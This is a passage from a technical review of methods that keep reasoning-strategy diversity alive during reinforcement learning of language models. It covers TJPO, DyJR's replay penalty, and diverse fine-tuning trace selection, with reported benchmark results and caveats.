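The best evidence for TJPO comes from a test of whether the extra routes were useful. The researchers chose tasks with known alternative solutions, then either told the agent to avoid certain locations or made those locations unavailable. Compared with the same training without the diversity term, TJPO raised success from 77.1% to 85.4% when the agent was told to avoid locations, and from 77.9% to 85.4% when they were unavailable. On the unchanged tasks, success fell from 99.2% to 97.5%. All these percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 240, so the gains would be 20 and 18 successes. They are probably not due to chance,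 but repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent.

Descriptors work well here because the user cares about the route itself. They are less useful when the measured feature is only a proxy for the strategy. For example, DIVER's equation bonus failed to preserve the original model's strategies. Developers also have to choose new descriptors for each kind of task, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice determines which behaviour becomes more varied.

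### Using the judge only to audit

Another option is to preserve variety by some other means and use a judge only to measure the result. The judge will still make mistakes, but training can't amplify them because the judge's verdicts don't affect the reward.

*DyJR* does this by storing recent correct responses, along with the probability that the model gave each token when it wrote them. The store accepts up to 20% of each step's rollouts for the first 20 steps and 5% afterwards, and it discards anything more than eight steps old. Alongside ordinary GRPO, the program penalises changes in the probabilities of the stored tokens. If $u$ is a token's current probability divided by its stored one, the penalty is

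$$f(u) = u \log u - (u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$$

The penalty is zero when $u = 1$ and grows if the probability moves in either direction, so it helps keep recent solutions available without pushing the model to repeat them more often.

The method can only slow the loss of a strategy, not bring back one that has vanished from recent responses. Because of the slope of $f$, the upward pull on a token is strongest when its probability has fallen to about 30% of the stored value, and it weakens below that. The store also doesn't select responses by strategy. It fills first with responses to prompts that the model usually answers correctly, and these may all use the same strategy.

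To test variety on database queries, the researchers fine-tuned a model on five families of response, each with its own opening phrase, such as "Query Plan" or "Divide and Conquer". They then sampled 32 responses per question and counted the opening phrases. Before reinforcement learning, about 80% of questions produced all five families. After GRPO, 95% produced only one. After DyJR, 89% produced at least two.

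This count didn't use a judge, and the reward did not encourage misleading opening phrases. But a response may still name one method in its opening phrase and then not follow it. Two of the families came from the outputs of particular models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so they may differ more in style than in method.

By GPT-5.6 Sol's count of strategies in mathematics, GRPO cut the share of problems with two or more strategies from 78% to 12%. With DyJR, the share was 58% and the mean number of strategies was 2.2. By either measure, DyJR avoided about 70% of the loss under GRPO.

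DyJR was also more accurate than GRPO, averaging 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks compared with 29.8%. Using the same stored responses for ordinary reward-based updates gave 32.6%, so much of the accuracy gain seems to come simply from reusing stored responses. The researchers didn't count strategies for that version, so it's unclear whether the penalty is what preserves them.

Developers can also select varied worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins, for use in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate examples. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) uses fixed rules to label the steps in each solution and turn their frequency, order and position into a list of numbers. A program groups similar lists, then repeatedly picks the solution furthest from those it has already chosen. This takes around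 three hours for about 2.1 million solutions on one machine without a graphics processor.

The rules can count a difference in wording as a difference in method, but the model can't learn to exploit this because the solutions already exist. Selecting the most distant examples can still favour oddities. All the solutions had passed an answer check, but Son and colleagues found that unusual correct solutions are somewhat more likely to contain flawed reasoning.

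Two models were fine-tuned on puzzle solutions, one on diverse solutions and the other on similar ones. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO), which included types of puzzle absent from fine-tuning. On those types, the model fine-tuned on diverse solutions had a pass@8 16.9 points higher. On ten mathematics benchmarks, the gain was 3.4 to 6.2 points when a single model had written all the candidate solutions.

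These comparisons probably overstate the practical benefit, because they compared the method with a deliberately narrow selection. On three public collections of solutions, the method also beat random selection and four other selection rules, but with relative gains of 1.2% to 10.8%.

One proposed explanation is that training on varied examples gives GRPO more groups with both right and wrong answers, the only groups it can learn from under a 0/1 reward. In a test before reinforcement learning, the model trained on diverse solutions produced such groups for 35 of 64 prompts and the other model for 30, which is weak support. After reinforcement learning on the puzzles, correct responses from the models trained on diverse solutions were 15–17% further apart in bigram distance. Bigram distance measures wording, so this doesn't establish that the models kept more strategies. A judge that played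 no part in training could count the strategies.
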